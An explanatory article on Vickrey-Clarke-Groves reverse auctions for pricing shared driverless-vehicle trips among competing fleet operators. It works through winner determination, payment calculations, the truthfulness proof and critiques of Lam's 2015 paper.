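# Vickrey-Clarke-Groves combinatorial auctions for pricing autonomous vehicle services

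## What is being auctioned, who bids, and what counts as social welfare?

A Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) combinatorial auction for autonomous vehicle services decides which company's driverless vehicles carry a customer and what the customer pays. Fleet operators bid for each trip, a broker accepts the cheapest combination of bids, and a payment rule removes the winners' incentive to overstate their costs. The method comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules that produce good results even when people are self-interested and have private information. Albert Lam's *Combinatorial Auction-Based Pricing for Multi-tenant Autonomous Vehicle Public Transportation System* (2015) applied it to driverless vehicles and tested it in simulations. A taxi app, by contrast, usually quotes a price that the customer can accept or decline.

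### One fleet and its control centre

Lam's auction builds on a transport system he had designed earlier with two colleagues. *Autonomous Vehicle Public Transportation System* (Lam, Leung and Chu, 2015) describes a service in which strangers share vehicles, as on a bus, but each customer travels from door to door, as in a taxi. One company owns all the vehicles, and a control centre directs them.

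A customer's request specifies the pickup and dropoff points, the longest ride the customer will accept, the window of time in which the trip may begin, and the number of seats. The control centre works in rounds, collecting requests and vehicle positions for a few minutes and then assigning the requests in a few seconds.

The assignment involves two linked calculations. One of them, scheduling, finds the cheapest set of routes that serves every accepted request, using distance travelled as a proxy for fuel. The routes must respect the pickup windows, ride limits and number of seats, and each must end at a refuelling station so that no vehicle runs out of fuel. Passengers already on board stay in their vehicle, but a customer who is still waiting may be moved to a different one if that lowers the total cost.

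Admission control decides which requests enter the schedule. It is needed because a single impossible request, such as one for a five-minute ride across a large city, would leave the scheduling problem with no solution. The control centre picks the most profitable set of feasible requests, where profit is revenue minus travel cost, and holds the others over for the next round.

Two features of this design matter for the auction. First, driverless vehicles follow the control centre's instructions, whereas a taxi driver may refuse a fare or pick up someone else on the way. Lam and colleagues count this as a main advantage, but it holds only within one company's fleet. Second, the profit calculation takes the revenue from each request as given. The customer and the control centre are assumed to have agreed on that amount, but the design does not specify how.

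### Several fleets and a broker

Lam adds pricing to the earlier model and replaces its single owner with several independent companies, called operators, that each run a fleet (hence "multi-tenant" in the title). The hope is that competition will lower prices and improve service. The control centre now acts as a broker between customers and operators instead of commanding all the vehicles.

When a request arrives, the broker passes it to all the operators. Each operator checks whether its vehicles could serve the trip and estimates the cost using the scheduling method just described. The natural estimate is the cost of the fleet's cheapest schedule with the new request minus the cost of its cheapest schedule without it. The trip adds little cost for an operator with a half-empty vehicle already heading the right way, but more for one whose nearest vehicle is across the river.

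The broker holds an auction only when two or more operators want the trip. If none do, the broker drops the request or keeps it for later. If exactly one does, that operator gets the trip. Lam calls this case simple, but the price is much less simple than the assignment, because the VCG rule cannot be applied without a rival bid. In the simulations, the customer of a lone operator pays what that operator asks.

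The broker in fact runs three auctions for each request, one for each type of service:

- In a **splittable** service the passengers may travel in more than one vehicle, though they need not.
- In a **non-splittable** service they must all share one vehicle, possibly with strangers.
- In a **private** service they have a vehicle to themselves, so the broker has to buy every seat in it, even for a party of two.

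The customer then sees three prices and chooses one, without learning which operators would provide the trip at each price. The broker notifies the winners for the chosen type, and they carry out the trip.

Lam calls the rule that turns bids into prices a "charging mechanism". In this literature, the phrase means a rule for setting the service charge, the price the customer pays for a trip, not a way to charge batteries. The term can be confusing because researchers have also used the same kind of auction to price electricity for electric vehicles.

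How much the choice of service matters depends on how many vehicles are available. Lam simulated 100 random cases for each number of operators, using five-seat vehicles with one to five seats free. With a single operator, 44 of the 100 three-seat requests could not be met. With five operators, every splittable request could be met, while 6 non-splittable and 74 private ones still failed. Lam takes the improvement as evidence for having several operators, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because each extra operator in the simulation also added a vehicle, and one company with five vehicles would have had the same seats to fill.

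### What the operators sell

The auction is for seats, which the broker buys on the customer's behalf. Because the bidders are the operators selling those seats and the lowest bids win, this is a reverse auction, the form that governments and firms use when they invite tenders for a contract.

Each operator submits combinatorial bids, each of which gives a total price for a number of seats. It might ask 6 for one seat, 7 for two and 7.50 for three. A single price per seat could not express this pattern, which is common because most of the expense is in sending the vehicle and another passenger on the same route adds little. An operator with only two free seats enters an extremely high price for three so that the bid never wins.

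"Combinatorial" is a slightly strong term for this auction. In the textbook chapter *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, Nisan calls an auction of identical units a multi-unit auction and uses "combinatorial" when the items differ. Lam treats the items as identical, assuming that all vehicles have the same capacity and that passengers care only about the number of seats. This keeps the problem small, but the model cannot represent a customer who trusts one company's driving software more than another's.

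An operator's true cost for a given number of seats, which Lam calls its valuation, is the least it would accept for providing them. Lam lets an operator add a guaranteed return to its running costs, but that return is part of the true cost only if the operator would refuse the trip without it. Any further markup raises the bid above the true cost. The true cost is private information because it depends on the locations and existing commitments of the operator's vehicles, and the broker sees only the bid.

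### Why not pay the winners what they ask?

Suppose one passenger wants one seat and two operators can provide it, North at a true cost of 7 and South at a true cost of 10. The broker gives the trip to the lower bidder and pays that operator its own bid. An operator's utility is the payment it receives minus its true cost, or zero if it loses.

If North bids its cost of 7, it wins and gains nothing. If it bids 9, it still wins and gains 2. It would do best to bid just under South, but it does not know what South will bid, and South has the same reason to bid above its cost. Suppose North expects South to bid 12 and so bids 11.50, while South, more cautious, bids 10.50. South wins. The passenger still gets across town, but the trip uses 10 in resources instead of 7.

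Padding does not always cause this sort of waste. Vickrey analyzed the reverse case in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), where buyers compete for one object and each draws its value at random from the same range, starting at zero. With N bidders, each bids (N − 1)/N of its value in equilibrium, which is half with two bidders and nine tenths with ten. Because everyone shades in the same proportion, the buyer with the highest value still wins. But this depends on the bidders being alike and reasoning alike, and there is little reason to expect that of fleets that differ in size and in where their vehicles are in a city.

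An auction is truthful, or strategy-proof, if bidding its true cost gives an operator at least as much utility as any other bid, whatever the others bid. It is individually rational if an operator that bids truthfully never makes a loss. Paying winners their own bids is individually rational, since North gets exactly its 7 back, but it is not truthful. Truthfulness therefore does not follow from individual rationality, although Lam suggests that it does by calling the VCG auction "individually rational and hence strategy-proof". This error matters little, because he also argues for truthfulness separately.

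Vickrey's remedy for tenders was to give the contract to the lowest bidder but pay the second-lowest bid. North would then receive 10 whether it bid 7 or 9, so padding its bid would gain it nothing. Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, found a pricing rule that leads people to reveal how much they value a shared good. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, looked for pay rules that would get the managers of a conglomerate's semi-independent units to report accurately to its head. Economists later combined the three ideas into one rule. *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, by Ausubel and Milgrom, explains that this rule can handle packages of different goods and works for buying as well as selling.

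### Whose welfare?

The case for the VCG rule is that it maximises social welfare, so it depends heavily on how that term is defined. Lam defines social welfare as the sum of the bidders' utilities, which is the total paid to the operators minus their true costs and does not include the customer.

This cannot be the right measure, because it would make the ideal auction the one that charges customers the most. When North is paid 10 for a trip that costs it 7, Lam's sum is 3. If South bids 14 instead of its true 10, North still wins, but its payment rises to 14 and the sum rises to 7. The trip is the same and the customer is 4 poorer, yet South's false bid has more than doubled measured welfare.

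The standard measure of social welfare, as Nisan defines it, is the sum of all players' valuations of an outcome, excluding payments. An operator's valuation of a trip it has to provide is minus its true cost. Nisan also accounts for parties that do not bid. When a government considers building a bridge, citizens report what the bridge is worth to them, and Nisan adds the government as another player so that the sum includes its expense. The customer in a transport auction must be added in the same way.

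Write V for the customer's value for the trip, C for the total true cost of providing it, and P for the price. The customer gains V − P and the operators together gain P − C, so

(V − P) + (P − C) = V − C.

The price cancels out of welfare, so it affects how the gain is divided between the customer and the operators but not its size. If the trip is worth 15 to the customer, welfare is 8 when North drives and 5 when South does, at any price.

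If a request will be served in any case, V is the same whoever serves it, so maximising welfare means minimising true cost. Lam's broker also tries to do this by picking the cheapest set of bids, so the fault in his definition does not affect how he chooses winners.

The words "in any case" matter, though. Suppose the trip is worth only 9 to the customer. North could provide it for 7, a gain of 2, but the second-lowest rule sets the price at 10, so a customer who is free to refuse will stay at home. Welfare can also be lost when the customer chooses among the three types of service. Say the splittable ride is worth 12 to a customer, costs 6 to provide and sells for 7, while the private ride is worth 16, costs 8 and sells for 12. The private ride creates more welfare, 8 against 6, but the customer picks the splittable ride because it leaves them a gain of 5 rather than 4.

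## How does the auction choose the winning operators?

The broker accepts the set of bids that supplies the requested seats at the lowest total price. Finding that set is called winner determination. Lam writes it as an integer linear program, which here means minimizing a weighted sum of whole-number variables, subject to limits on other weighted sums of those variables.

In a small example, a customer wants three seats. Operator A asks 5 for one seat, 8 for two and 11 for three. Operator B asks 6, 9 and 11.5 for the same numbers of seats. Operator C has only one free seat and asks 2 for it. No vehicle is empty, and for now every bid equals the operator's true cost.

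### The program for a splittable ride

Suppose K operators want to serve a request for q seats and every vehicle has Q seats, with q no larger than Q. (The broker breaks a larger party into several requests.) Write bₖ(m) for the total price that operator k asks for m seats. Let xₖ(m) be 1 if the broker accepts that bid and 0 if it does not. When the passengers may travel in more than one vehicle, the broker chooses the x's to

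minimise Σₖ Σₘ bₖ(m) xₖ(m)

subject to

- Σₘ xₖ(m) ≤ 1 for every operator k
- Σₖ Σₘ m xₖ(m) ≥ q
- xₖ(m) = 0 or 1 for every k and m

The sums over k run through the operators, and the sums over m run through the numbers of seats from 1 to Q. A rejected bid has x = 0, so the quantity to minimise is the total price of the accepted bids. The limit Σₘ xₖ(m) ≤ 1 lets the broker accept at most one bid from each operator. The condition with q requires the accepted bids to supply at least q seats in total. Each x must be 0 or 1, so the broker cannot accept part of a bid.

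A vehicle's five seats are interchangeable, so each operator needs only five bids, one for each number of seats, rather than the 31 combinations it could bid on if the seats were distinct. With K operators, the broker faces 5K yes-or-no choices, or 15 when there are three operators.

The limit of one bid per operator is effectively a limit of one bid per vehicle. An operator that wants to offer two vehicles for the same request enters the auction as two bidders, which Lam calls virtual operators.

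### Why one bid is enough, and why no seat goes to waste

Lam assumes that an operator's bids are concave, meaning that each additional seat raises the bid, but by no more than the previous seat did. A's bids rise by 5, then 3, then 3, and B's by 6, 3 and 2.5. This assumption fits trips on which an extra passenger adds little to the cost.

When bids are concave, no operator wins with more than one bid. If the broker accepted A's bids for one seat and for two, for example, it would pay 5 + 8 = 13 for three seats that A offers together for 11. The same is true of any operator, because two separate bids include the expensive first seat twice. This requires the first seat to cost at least as much as the second one adds. If an operator asks 1, 5 and 8 for one, two and three seats, the third seat adds less than the second (3 rather than 4), but its bids for one seat and for two total 6, less than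 the 8 it asks for three.

The limit of one bid per operator would be redundant if bids always followed the pattern, but Lam keeps it because they may not. A shortage of free seats is enough to break the pattern, because the prohibitive price on the missing seats makes the operator's asking price jump. For example, an operator with two free seats might ask 3 for one seat, 4 for two and a million for three. Without the limit, a broker buying three seats could accept both the one-seat and two-seat bids, assigning three passengers to a vehicle with room for two.

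Lam's other lemma is that the broker never buys more than the q seats requested for a splittable ride. Suppose the accepted bids supplied four seats to a customer who wanted three. The broker could take one seat fewer from one of the winners, by switching to that operator's next smaller bid or by dropping a one-seat bid. Bids rise with the number of seats, so either change would lower the total, and the four-seat set could not have been the cheapest. Lam still writes the condition as "at least q" rather than "exactly q" because most solvers handle inequalities better than equalities.

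### The cheapest combination

With surplus seats ruled out, the example leaves seven ways to supply three seats:

| Seats from A | Seats from B | Seats from C | Total of the bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 8 + 2 = 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 9 + 2 = 11 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 11.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 + 6 + 2 = 13 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 8 + 6 = 14 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 + 9 = 14 |

C and A win, with one passenger in C's vehicle and two in A's. Splitting the party saves money here because C's seat costs 2, while a third seat in A's vehicle would add 3. Splits between A and B are the most expensive options in the table because both operators have to pay to send a vehicle. A split is cheapest only when some operator's first seat is unusually cheap, as it might be if that operator's vehicle were already passing the pickup point.

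### Keeping the party together

For a non-splittable ride, Lam replaces the limit of one accepted bid per operator with a limit of one accepted bid overall:

Σₖ Σₘ xₖ(m) ≤ 1.

Nothing else in the program changes. The single accepted bid must cover the whole party, so the broker accepts the lowest price for q seats. In the example, C is the cheapest operator per seat but cannot take part, and A wins with a price of 11 against B's 11.5.

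For private service, the auction still accepts at most one bid but requires all Q seats in the vehicle instead of q. Only an operator with an empty vehicle can offer that, so the example has no winner. The program would still return an answer, at an absurd total, because the unavailable combinations have prices too. The broker has to treat such a total as a failure.

Some of the failure counts in Lam's simulations look wrong. With one operator, 87 of 100 private requests failed because the vehicle was not empty. If five operators' vehicles were independent, all five would be partly full about half the time (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50), yet Lam reports 74 failures in 100. With ten operators, non-splittable requests for three seats failed 6 times and those for four seats only 3 times, although any vehicle with four free seats also has three. The finding that private rides are the hardest to supply does not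 depend on these figures, because it follows from the programs.

So does a ranking of the totals. Any outcome that meets the private conditions also meets the non-splittable ones, since a bid for Q seats covers a party of q. Any outcome that meets the non-splittable conditions also meets the splittable ones, since one accepted bid overall means at most one per operator. All three programs minimise the same sum, and a search over a wider set of outcomes can only match or beat a search over a narrower one. If pˢ, pⁿ and pᵖ are the lowest totals for the splittable, non-splittable and private services, then

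pˢ ≤ pⁿ ≤ pᵖ.

In the example, pˢ is 10 and pⁿ is 11. The ranking assumes that each operator enters the same bids in all three auctions, as Lam's operators do. It compares bid totals, which are lower than the prices customers pay under the VCG rule.

### How much computing it takes

Choosing the winners in Lam's auctions is computationally easy. The non-splittable and private auctions require only a search for the lowest price. Winner determination in general is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. Lam raises this concern by noting that integer programming is in NP, but NP also contains easy problems.

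The splittable auction looks harder. If 100 operators each have five free seats, they can divide a five-seat request among themselves in about 92 million ways. The most similar problem in the literature is hard in general. In *Approximately-Strategyproof and Tractable Multi-Unit Auctions*, Kothari, Parkes and Suri (2002) study a buyer who wants a fixed number of identical units from sellers with falling unit prices and limited capacity. They point out that this problem includes the knapsack problem, in which one must choose objects of different sizes and values to fill a bag. Without the capacity limits, a simple greedy method would solve the buyer's problem.

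Lam's auction remains practical to solve because the customer wants so few units. *Efficient Multi-Resource, Multi-Unit VCG Auction* (Funaro, Agmon Ben-Yehuda and Schuster, 2019) describes a method for auctioning computing power that merges bidders one at a time, and it is short enough to do by hand here. The method starts with A's costs for zero, one, two and three seats, which are 0, 5, 8 and 11. It then merges B by finding the cheapest way for A and B together to supply each number of seats. B never lowers the cost, so the list stays the same. After C is merged, one seat costs 2, two cost 7 (one from C and one from A), and three cost 10, the total in the top row of the table.

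For a five-seat request, each merge compares at most 21 ways to divide the seats, so 100 operators require about 2,100 comparisons instead of 92 million. The general problem is still hard, because the work in each merge grows with the square of the number of units. A request for a million units would need about 500 billion comparisons per merge.

VCG payments require more computation because each winner's payment depends on what the cheapest outcome would have been without that winner. Lam solves the program once with all K operators and once without each of them, or K + 1 times for each type of service. Kothari and colleagues repeat the calculation only for the winning sellers, which is enough because removing a loser doesn't change the outcome. A five-seat request has at most five winners, so it needs at most six runs, however many operators bid. The example needs three: one with everyone,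 one without A and one without C.

Funaro and colleagues save more by merging the bidders in both directions, first to last and last to first. To find the best outcome without a given bidder, they join the list for everyone before it to the list for everyone after it.

Lam timed his procedure on a desktop computer with CPLEX, a commercial solver, averaging 100 random cases for each of 5, 10, 30, 50 and 100 operators. The time grew roughly in proportion to the number of operators, as expected from K + 1 runs of similar length, and Lam judges it "reasonably short" for a practical system. The three services took about the same time, even though two of them only require finding the lowest number in a list. This suggests that much of the time went into setting up the solver and that a purpose-built program would be far faster.

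The test used random bids, so it left out the work operators do to estimate their costs, which is probably the heavier task. Lam adds that computers could run the auctions for different requests in parallel. However, Yu, Lam and Lu (2018), in *Double Auction-based Pricing Mechanism for Autonomous Vehicle Public Transportation System*, argue that settling requests separately reduces welfare.

### When the items differ

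The search becomes harder when bidders want particular items and not just a number of them, as they would in a transport auction that covered many trips at once. Kang (2026), in *Learning Structural Hardness for Combinatorial Auctions*, ran the commercial solver Gurobi on standard test auctions of different items. Gurobi found the best outcome in 0.1 seconds with 100 items and 500 bids, 1 second with 256 items and 1,000 bids, and 4.5 seconds with 512 items and 2,000 bids. When limited to 10 milliseconds, its answers fell 14 to 20 per cent short of the best total.

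Takalloo, Bogyrbayeva and colleagues (2020), in *Solving the Winner Determination Problem in Combinatorial Auctions for Fractional Ownership of Autonomous Vehicles*, designed an auction in which customers bid for weekly time slots in a driverless car that they lease together. CPLEX solved every test case with 5 cars and up to 250 bidders within an hour, but none with 10 cars and 250 or 300 bidders. Besides size, one cause is symmetry. Swapping the customers of two identical cars produces an equivalent outcome, and the solver has to deal with all such duplicates. Lam's program avoids this kind of duplication within a vehicle by counting seats instead of identifying each one.

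Takalloo and colleagues therefore also used a shortcut that filled the cars one at a time and took under two minutes. For the cases CPLEX could not finish, the shortcut's totals were on average within 7 per cent (250 bidders) and 13 per cent (300 bidders) of an upper limit on the best possible total.

Other shortcuts can do much worse. A common one accepts the most valuable bid first, then the next most valuable that still fits, and so on. Kang designed auctions to make this method fail, in which one large bid blocks several small ones that are worth more together (for example, 100 against 120). The total value fell short by 4 to 59 per cent in these auctions, compared with about 1 per cent in ordinary random cases.

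Seat counts can lead to the same kind of mistake. Suppose three passengers need seats, C offers one seat for 2, and the only other operator, D, asks 5 for one seat, 6 for two and 7 for three. A broker that starts with the lowest price per seat takes C's seat, because D's lowest price per seat is 2.33, and then pays D 6 for the other two. The total is 8, although D would have carried all three passengers for 7.

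The broker does not need shortcuts for a request this small. A shortcut that misses the best outcome loses some of the saving, and *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (2011) explains that VCG payments may then no longer make truthful bidding the best strategy.

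## How is each winner paid, and why does truthful bidding pay?

The VCG rule pays each winner an amount that depends on the other operators' bids. To calculate it, the broker takes the lowest total price for filling the request without that winner and subtracts what the other operators ask for their part in the chosen outcome.

In symbols, an outcome x is a division of the seats among the operators. Let Rₖ(x) be the total that operator k's rivals ask for their seats in x, let x* be the outcome the broker chooses, and let p₋ₖ be the lowest total the broker could reach if k had not bid. Operator k receives

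tₖ = p₋ₖ − Rₖ(x*).

In the three-seat example, A carries two passengers at 8 and C carries one at 2. Without A, the cheapest option would be two seats from B and one from C, for 11. C asks 2, so A receives 11 − 2 = 9. Without C, A would carry all three passengers for 11. A asks 8 for two, so C receives 11 − 8 = 3. B receives nothing, because the cheapest total is 10 with or without its bids, and A and C's bids make up all of that 10. The customer pays 9 + 3 = 12 for a service that costs 10 to provide, and in other cases the gap can be much wider.

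The same payment has another form. If p* is the lowest total with everyone taking part, then

tₖ = bₖ(x*) + (p₋ₖ − p*),

where bₖ(x*) is what k asks for its seats in the chosen outcome. A winner gets its own bid back plus the saving that its presence brings, which for A is 8 + (11 − 10). A higher bid seems to earn more here, but it also raises p* by the same amount, and the two changes cancel for as long as the operator keeps the same job.

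If the ride cannot be split, A wins alone with its bid of 11 and receives B's bid of 11.5, as in Vickrey's second-price tender. The customer would therefore pay less to keep the party together (11.5) than to let the broker split it (12), although the split ride costs less to provide.

### What A can change by bidding differently

Suppose A asks 8.5 for two seats instead of its true cost of 8. The cheapest combination is still two seats from A and one from C, now totaling 10.5, and A still receives 11 − 2 = 9. Only C's payment changes, dropping to 11 − 8.5 = 2.5.

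If A asks 9.5, the same split would cost 11.5, and the broker has two cheaper options at 11 each. If it uses B and C instead, A earns nothing. If it puts all three passengers in A's vehicle, A receives 11 for a trip that costs it 11. Either way, A loses its profit of 1.

Bidding too low can be worse. B's true cost for two seats is 9. If it asks 7.5, B and C together ask 9.5, which is less than the 10 that A and C ask, so B wins. It receives 10 − 2 = 8 and loses 1 on the trip.

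A's position is that of a shopper with a fixed price list. Its rivals' bids determine what it would receive for each number of seats, and its own bids determine only which line of the list applies:

| Outcome | Rivals' bids | A receives | A's true cost | A's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carries two, C one | 2 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| A carries three | 0 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| B carries two, C one | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
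| A, B and C carry one each | 8 | 3 | 5 | −2 |

No bid from A can lead to any other outcome, because the broker could always replace one of the rivals' bids with something cheaper. Bidding truthfully gets A the outcome on the top line, which is the best one.

### The proof that truthful bidding is best

Let cₖ(x) be operator k's true cost of doing its part in outcome x. Its profit is its payment minus that cost:

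uₖ = p₋ₖ − [Rₖ(x*) + cₖ(x*)].

The broker calculates p₋ₖ without using k's bids, so k cannot change it. Operator k's bids affect its earnings only by influencing which outcome the broker chooses. Operator k earns the most when the broker chooses the outcome that minimizes Rₖ(x) + cₖ(x).

The broker chooses the outcome x that minimizes Rₖ(x) + bₖ(x). When k bids its true costs, bₖ equals cₖ, so the broker minimizes Rₖ(x) + cₖ(x) and chooses the outcome that is best for k. Any other bid leads to an outcome that is equally good for k or worse.

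This argument holds whether or not the rivals are honest. Rₖ contains whatever they bid, so bidding truthfully is A's best reply even if B is bluffing, and A does not need to guess what the others will ask.

If the rivals bid truthfully, Rₖ(x) + cₖ(x) is the total true cost of the trip, and each operator's profit is largest exactly when that cost is smallest. Nisan and Ronen's *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* expresses this in a lemma, where a participant's gain equals the total welfare, calculated from its own true valuation and the others' declared ones, plus an amount it cannot influence.

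### The proof that a truthful operator never loses

With truthful bids, the bracket in the profit formula equals p*, so

uₖ = p₋ₖ − p*.

Every outcome that is possible without k remains possible when k joins, since k can carry nobody. Adding options cannot raise a minimum, so p* is never above p₋ₖ and the profit is never negative. A's profit is 11 − 10 = 1.

The argument fails if the request cannot be filled without k, because p₋ₖ then does not exist. If B were absent from the example, nobody could replace A, because C has only one seat. If C then entered a prohibitive price of a million for three seats, the formula would award A 999,998. Lam excludes auctions with a single bidder, but the same problem can occur with five bidders if only one has an empty vehicle and the customer wants a private ride.

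Nisan and Ronen avoid the problem in a network example by assuming that no single owner controls every route. *Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning* (2026) lets the buyer buy nothing, so no seller receives more than its service is worth to the buyer. A broker could do the same if it knew what the trip was worth to the customer.

### Are truthful bids necessary?

Lam's Theorem 2 is that accepting the lowest total of bids can maximise social welfare "if and only if" all operators bid their true valuations. Once welfare is defined by true costs, the "if" half is right, but the "only if" half is wrong because the bids only have to make the welfare-maximising outcome the cheapest. When A asks 8.5 for two seats, the broker still hires A and C, and the trip still costs 10. If all three operators padded every bid by 10 per cent, every total would rise by 10 per cent and the same outcome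 would still be cheapest.

The mistake is in the last step of the proof, which infers "the bids equal the valuations" from "the two minimisation problems are equivalent". Two problems can have the same solution even if their numbers differ. Lam then derives a corollary "by contraposition", that the allocation "may not be" optimal when some bids are false. This corollary is true, but weaker than the contrapositive of his theorem. The proof of truthfulness above does not need the faulty half.

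Lam also ran a numerical check on one random case with 100 operators, raising the winners' bids by 20 and 50 per cent. Operator 69 won a one-seat request and received 0.0295. It received the same amount when its bid was 20 per cent higher, and lost the trip to operator 82 when its bid was 50 per cent higher.

For four seats, operators 60, 69, 79 and 82 each received 0.0524 when they bid truthfully. After all four raised their bids by 20 per cent, 69, 79 and 82 each received 0.0577. Lam attributes the increase to operator 60, which had priced itself out of the auction, and calls the others' gain from their own overbidding an illusion. He is right that their own higher bids did not help them, but they did receive more money because several bids changed at once. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers one operator changing its bids while the others keep theirs the same.

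### Could some other rule do the same job?

The proof of truthfulness used only one fact about p₋ₖ, that it does not depend on k's bids. Any payment of the form

hₖ − Rₖ(x*)

would therefore work, as long as hₖ depends only on the rivals' bids. These are Groves payments, and there are endlessly many of them. The broker could add 50 to everyone's payment, or subtract 50, and the operators would have no reason to change their bids.

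Only the VCG version also ensures that no bidder loses money by taking part and that the broker pays losing bidders nothing. Suppose k's costs are so high that it never wins. The broker then picks the cheapest outcome among the rivals, with total p₋ₖ, and k receives hₖ − p₋ₖ. If this is negative, k loses money by taking part, and if it is positive, the broker pays k to do nothing, so hₖ must equal p₋ₖ. Because hₖ cannot depend on k's bids, it has the same value when k's costs are low and k wins. The lecture notes *Uniqueness of the VCG Mechanism*, from Brown University, single out the rule by the same two requirements.

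Green and Laffont (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that only Groves rules get both truthful bids and the cheapest outcome when participants could have any preferences at all. Their proof relied on that wide range of preferences, but fleets are more predictable. An operator's cost rises with each seat, usually by less each time. A broker that knows this might hope to find a rule outside the Groves family that gets the same results at a lower price.

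Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, showed that this kind of knowledge does not help. Groves payments are still the only ones that work when the set of possible cost functions is "smoothly connected", meaning that a smooth path of possible cost functions joins any two of them. Every convex set qualifies, because it contains every mixture of any two of its members. The concave costs that Lam assumes form a convex set, and Holmström lists concave functions among his examples. For instance, the costs halfway between A's and B's are 5.5, 8.5 and 11.25, which also rise by shrinking steps.

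If the broker adds a bonus to A's payment that grows with A's own bid, A will ask 8.5 instead of 8, keep the same job and collect a larger bonus. If the bonus shrinks as the bid rises, A will ask a little less than 8. To keep bids truthful, the bonus must therefore be constant as long as the outcome stays the same. It also cannot jump when the outcome changes, because an operator whose costs lie right at the switching point is otherwise indifferent between the two outcomes and would misreport for any extra money. The bonus therefore never changes along a smooth path of costs.

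The argument fails when there are gaps between the possible costs. In the earlier example, South can carry the single passenger for 10. If the broker knows that North's cost is either 7 or 12, it can promise North 7 for reporting 7 and nothing for reporting 12. North gains nothing by claiming 12 if its true cost is 7, and would lose 5 by claiming 7 if its true cost is 12. When North's cost is 7, the passenger pays 7 instead of the VCG price of 10. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design* (2025) derives the best efficient payments when possible costs have gaps like this. These payments are of little use for fleets, whose costs vary continuously with the position of their vehicles.

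Holmström regarded his theorem as bad news, since Groves payments have drawbacks and restricting preferences does not usually allow an alternative. He added that some of these drawbacks can be removed if telling the truth only has to be best on average, given what each participant believes about the others. Under suitable independence assumptions, however, the payments must still equal Groves payments in expectation. A broker that objects to paying 12 for a 10 service will have to give something up, such as always choosing the cheapest outcome.

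### What the proof takes for granted

In the profit formula, an operator's cost depends only on its own part of the outcome, and Lam explicitly assumes that each bidder cares only about what it receives. But suppose C is a new entrant, and A expects to lose 1.5 in future business every time C wins a trip. Truthful bidding then leaves A with 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. If A instead asks 9.90 for three seats, below its cost of 11, it wins all three, receives 11 and breaks even. C gets nothing, and the trip costs 11 instead of 10. The general VCG rule accepts a value for every complete outcome, so in principle A could include the expected loss from C's winning in its valuation, but Lam's bids cover only numbers of seats.

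A different problem arises when one operator has information about another's costs. Loiseau, Mauras and Xu (2026), in *Complexity of Auctions with Interdependence*, give an example with two contractors and a house. Bob would rebuild the house for 10. Alice would renovate it for 1 if it is in good condition and 100 if it is not, and only Bob knows which. The house is in good condition, so Alice should get the job. But if Bob reports that it is in bad condition, a reverse second-price auction puts Alice's cost at 100, gives Bob the contract and pays him 100. Tossing a coin would remove the incentive to lie, but the expected cost would be 5.5 instead of 1. Something similar could happen if one fleet had just driven the route and knew that a road was flooded.

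The proof also covers only one auction at a time, while Lam's broker runs three for each request, and the three combined are not truthful even though each is truthful by itself. With truthful bids, the customer in the example sees a price of 12 for the splittable ride and 11.5 for the non-splittable one. The non-splittable ride is cheaper and more comfortable, so the customer takes it, and A earns 0.5. Now suppose A raises its three-seat bid from 11 to 13 and keeps its other bids the same. B wins the non-splittable auction, and its price rises to 13. In the splittable auction, A still carries two passengers for 9, while C's payment rises to 11.5 − 8 = 3.5, for a total of 12.5. Unless the customer would pay at least 0.5 more to keep the party together, they now choose the splittable ride, and A earns 1.

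Separate requests are linked too. If an operator with one free seat bids on two requests in the same round, its cost of serving one depends on whether it wins the other, so it has no single true cost to report. Lam treats requests as independent once scheduling is complete.

Finally, the operators must not make side deals. A receives 11 minus C's bid, so A gains one unit for every unit C cuts from its bid, which gives the two a reason to collude.

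### When the broker misses the cheapest outcome

The proof also depends on the broker finding the exact minimum. Suppose the broker instead uses a greedy rule, repeatedly accepting the offer with the lowest price per seat among those that still fit, until the request is full. A customer wants three seats. X can supply at most two, at a true cost of 3 for one seat or 4 for two. Y's true costs are 4, 6 and 7 for one, two and three seats. Both bid truthfully.

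The rule takes X's two seats first because they are the cheapest, at 2 each, and then buys one seat from Y for 4. The total is 8, although Y would have carried everyone for 7. Without X, the rule would have bought three seats from Y for 7. X is therefore paid the difference between Y's two costs, 7 − 4 = 3, but its own cost is 4.

X would do better to overbid. If it asks 5 for two seats, or 2.50 each, the broker's rule selects Y's three seats instead, at about 2.33 each. X then sells nothing and breaks even instead of losing 1. Its false bid also corrects the broker's mistake and cuts the cost of the trip from 8 to 7. Nisan and Ronen point out that, under VCG payments with an inexact algorithm, a participant gains by lying only when the lie "helps" the algorithm find a better outcome.

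In *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions*, Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham (2002) found that VCG-style payments do not make a greedy rule for selling goods truthful. They designed a payment scheme that does, but only for a restricted class of bidders.

A better shortcut might not solve the problem. Nisan and Ronen proved that, for a wide class of cost-minimisation problems, a truthful auction with VCG payments either always finds the optimum or sometimes gives a result arbitrarily far from it. Lam's splittable auction belongs to this class if operators may have any costs and the broker buys exactly the seats requested.

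The proof starts from a set of bids for which the algorithm does not choose the cheapest outcome. One operator at a time then raises its bids on everything outside that outcome. The algorithm cannot switch to the cheapest outcome, because the operator would then profit from overstating its costs and the auction would not be truthful. So the algorithm keeps choosing outcomes that contain at least one raised bid, and their cost grows without limit while the cost of the cheapest outcome stays the same.

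An auction can avoid this dilemma only by searching a smaller set of outcomes exactly. The non-splittable auction, for example, is truthful because it considers only single-vehicle outcomes and finds the cheapest. For splittable requests, however, its result can be as bad as the theorem allows. In the running example it costs 11 instead of 10, but if A and B each had a cost of 1,000 for the third seat, it would cost more than 1,000, while the split with C would still cost 10.

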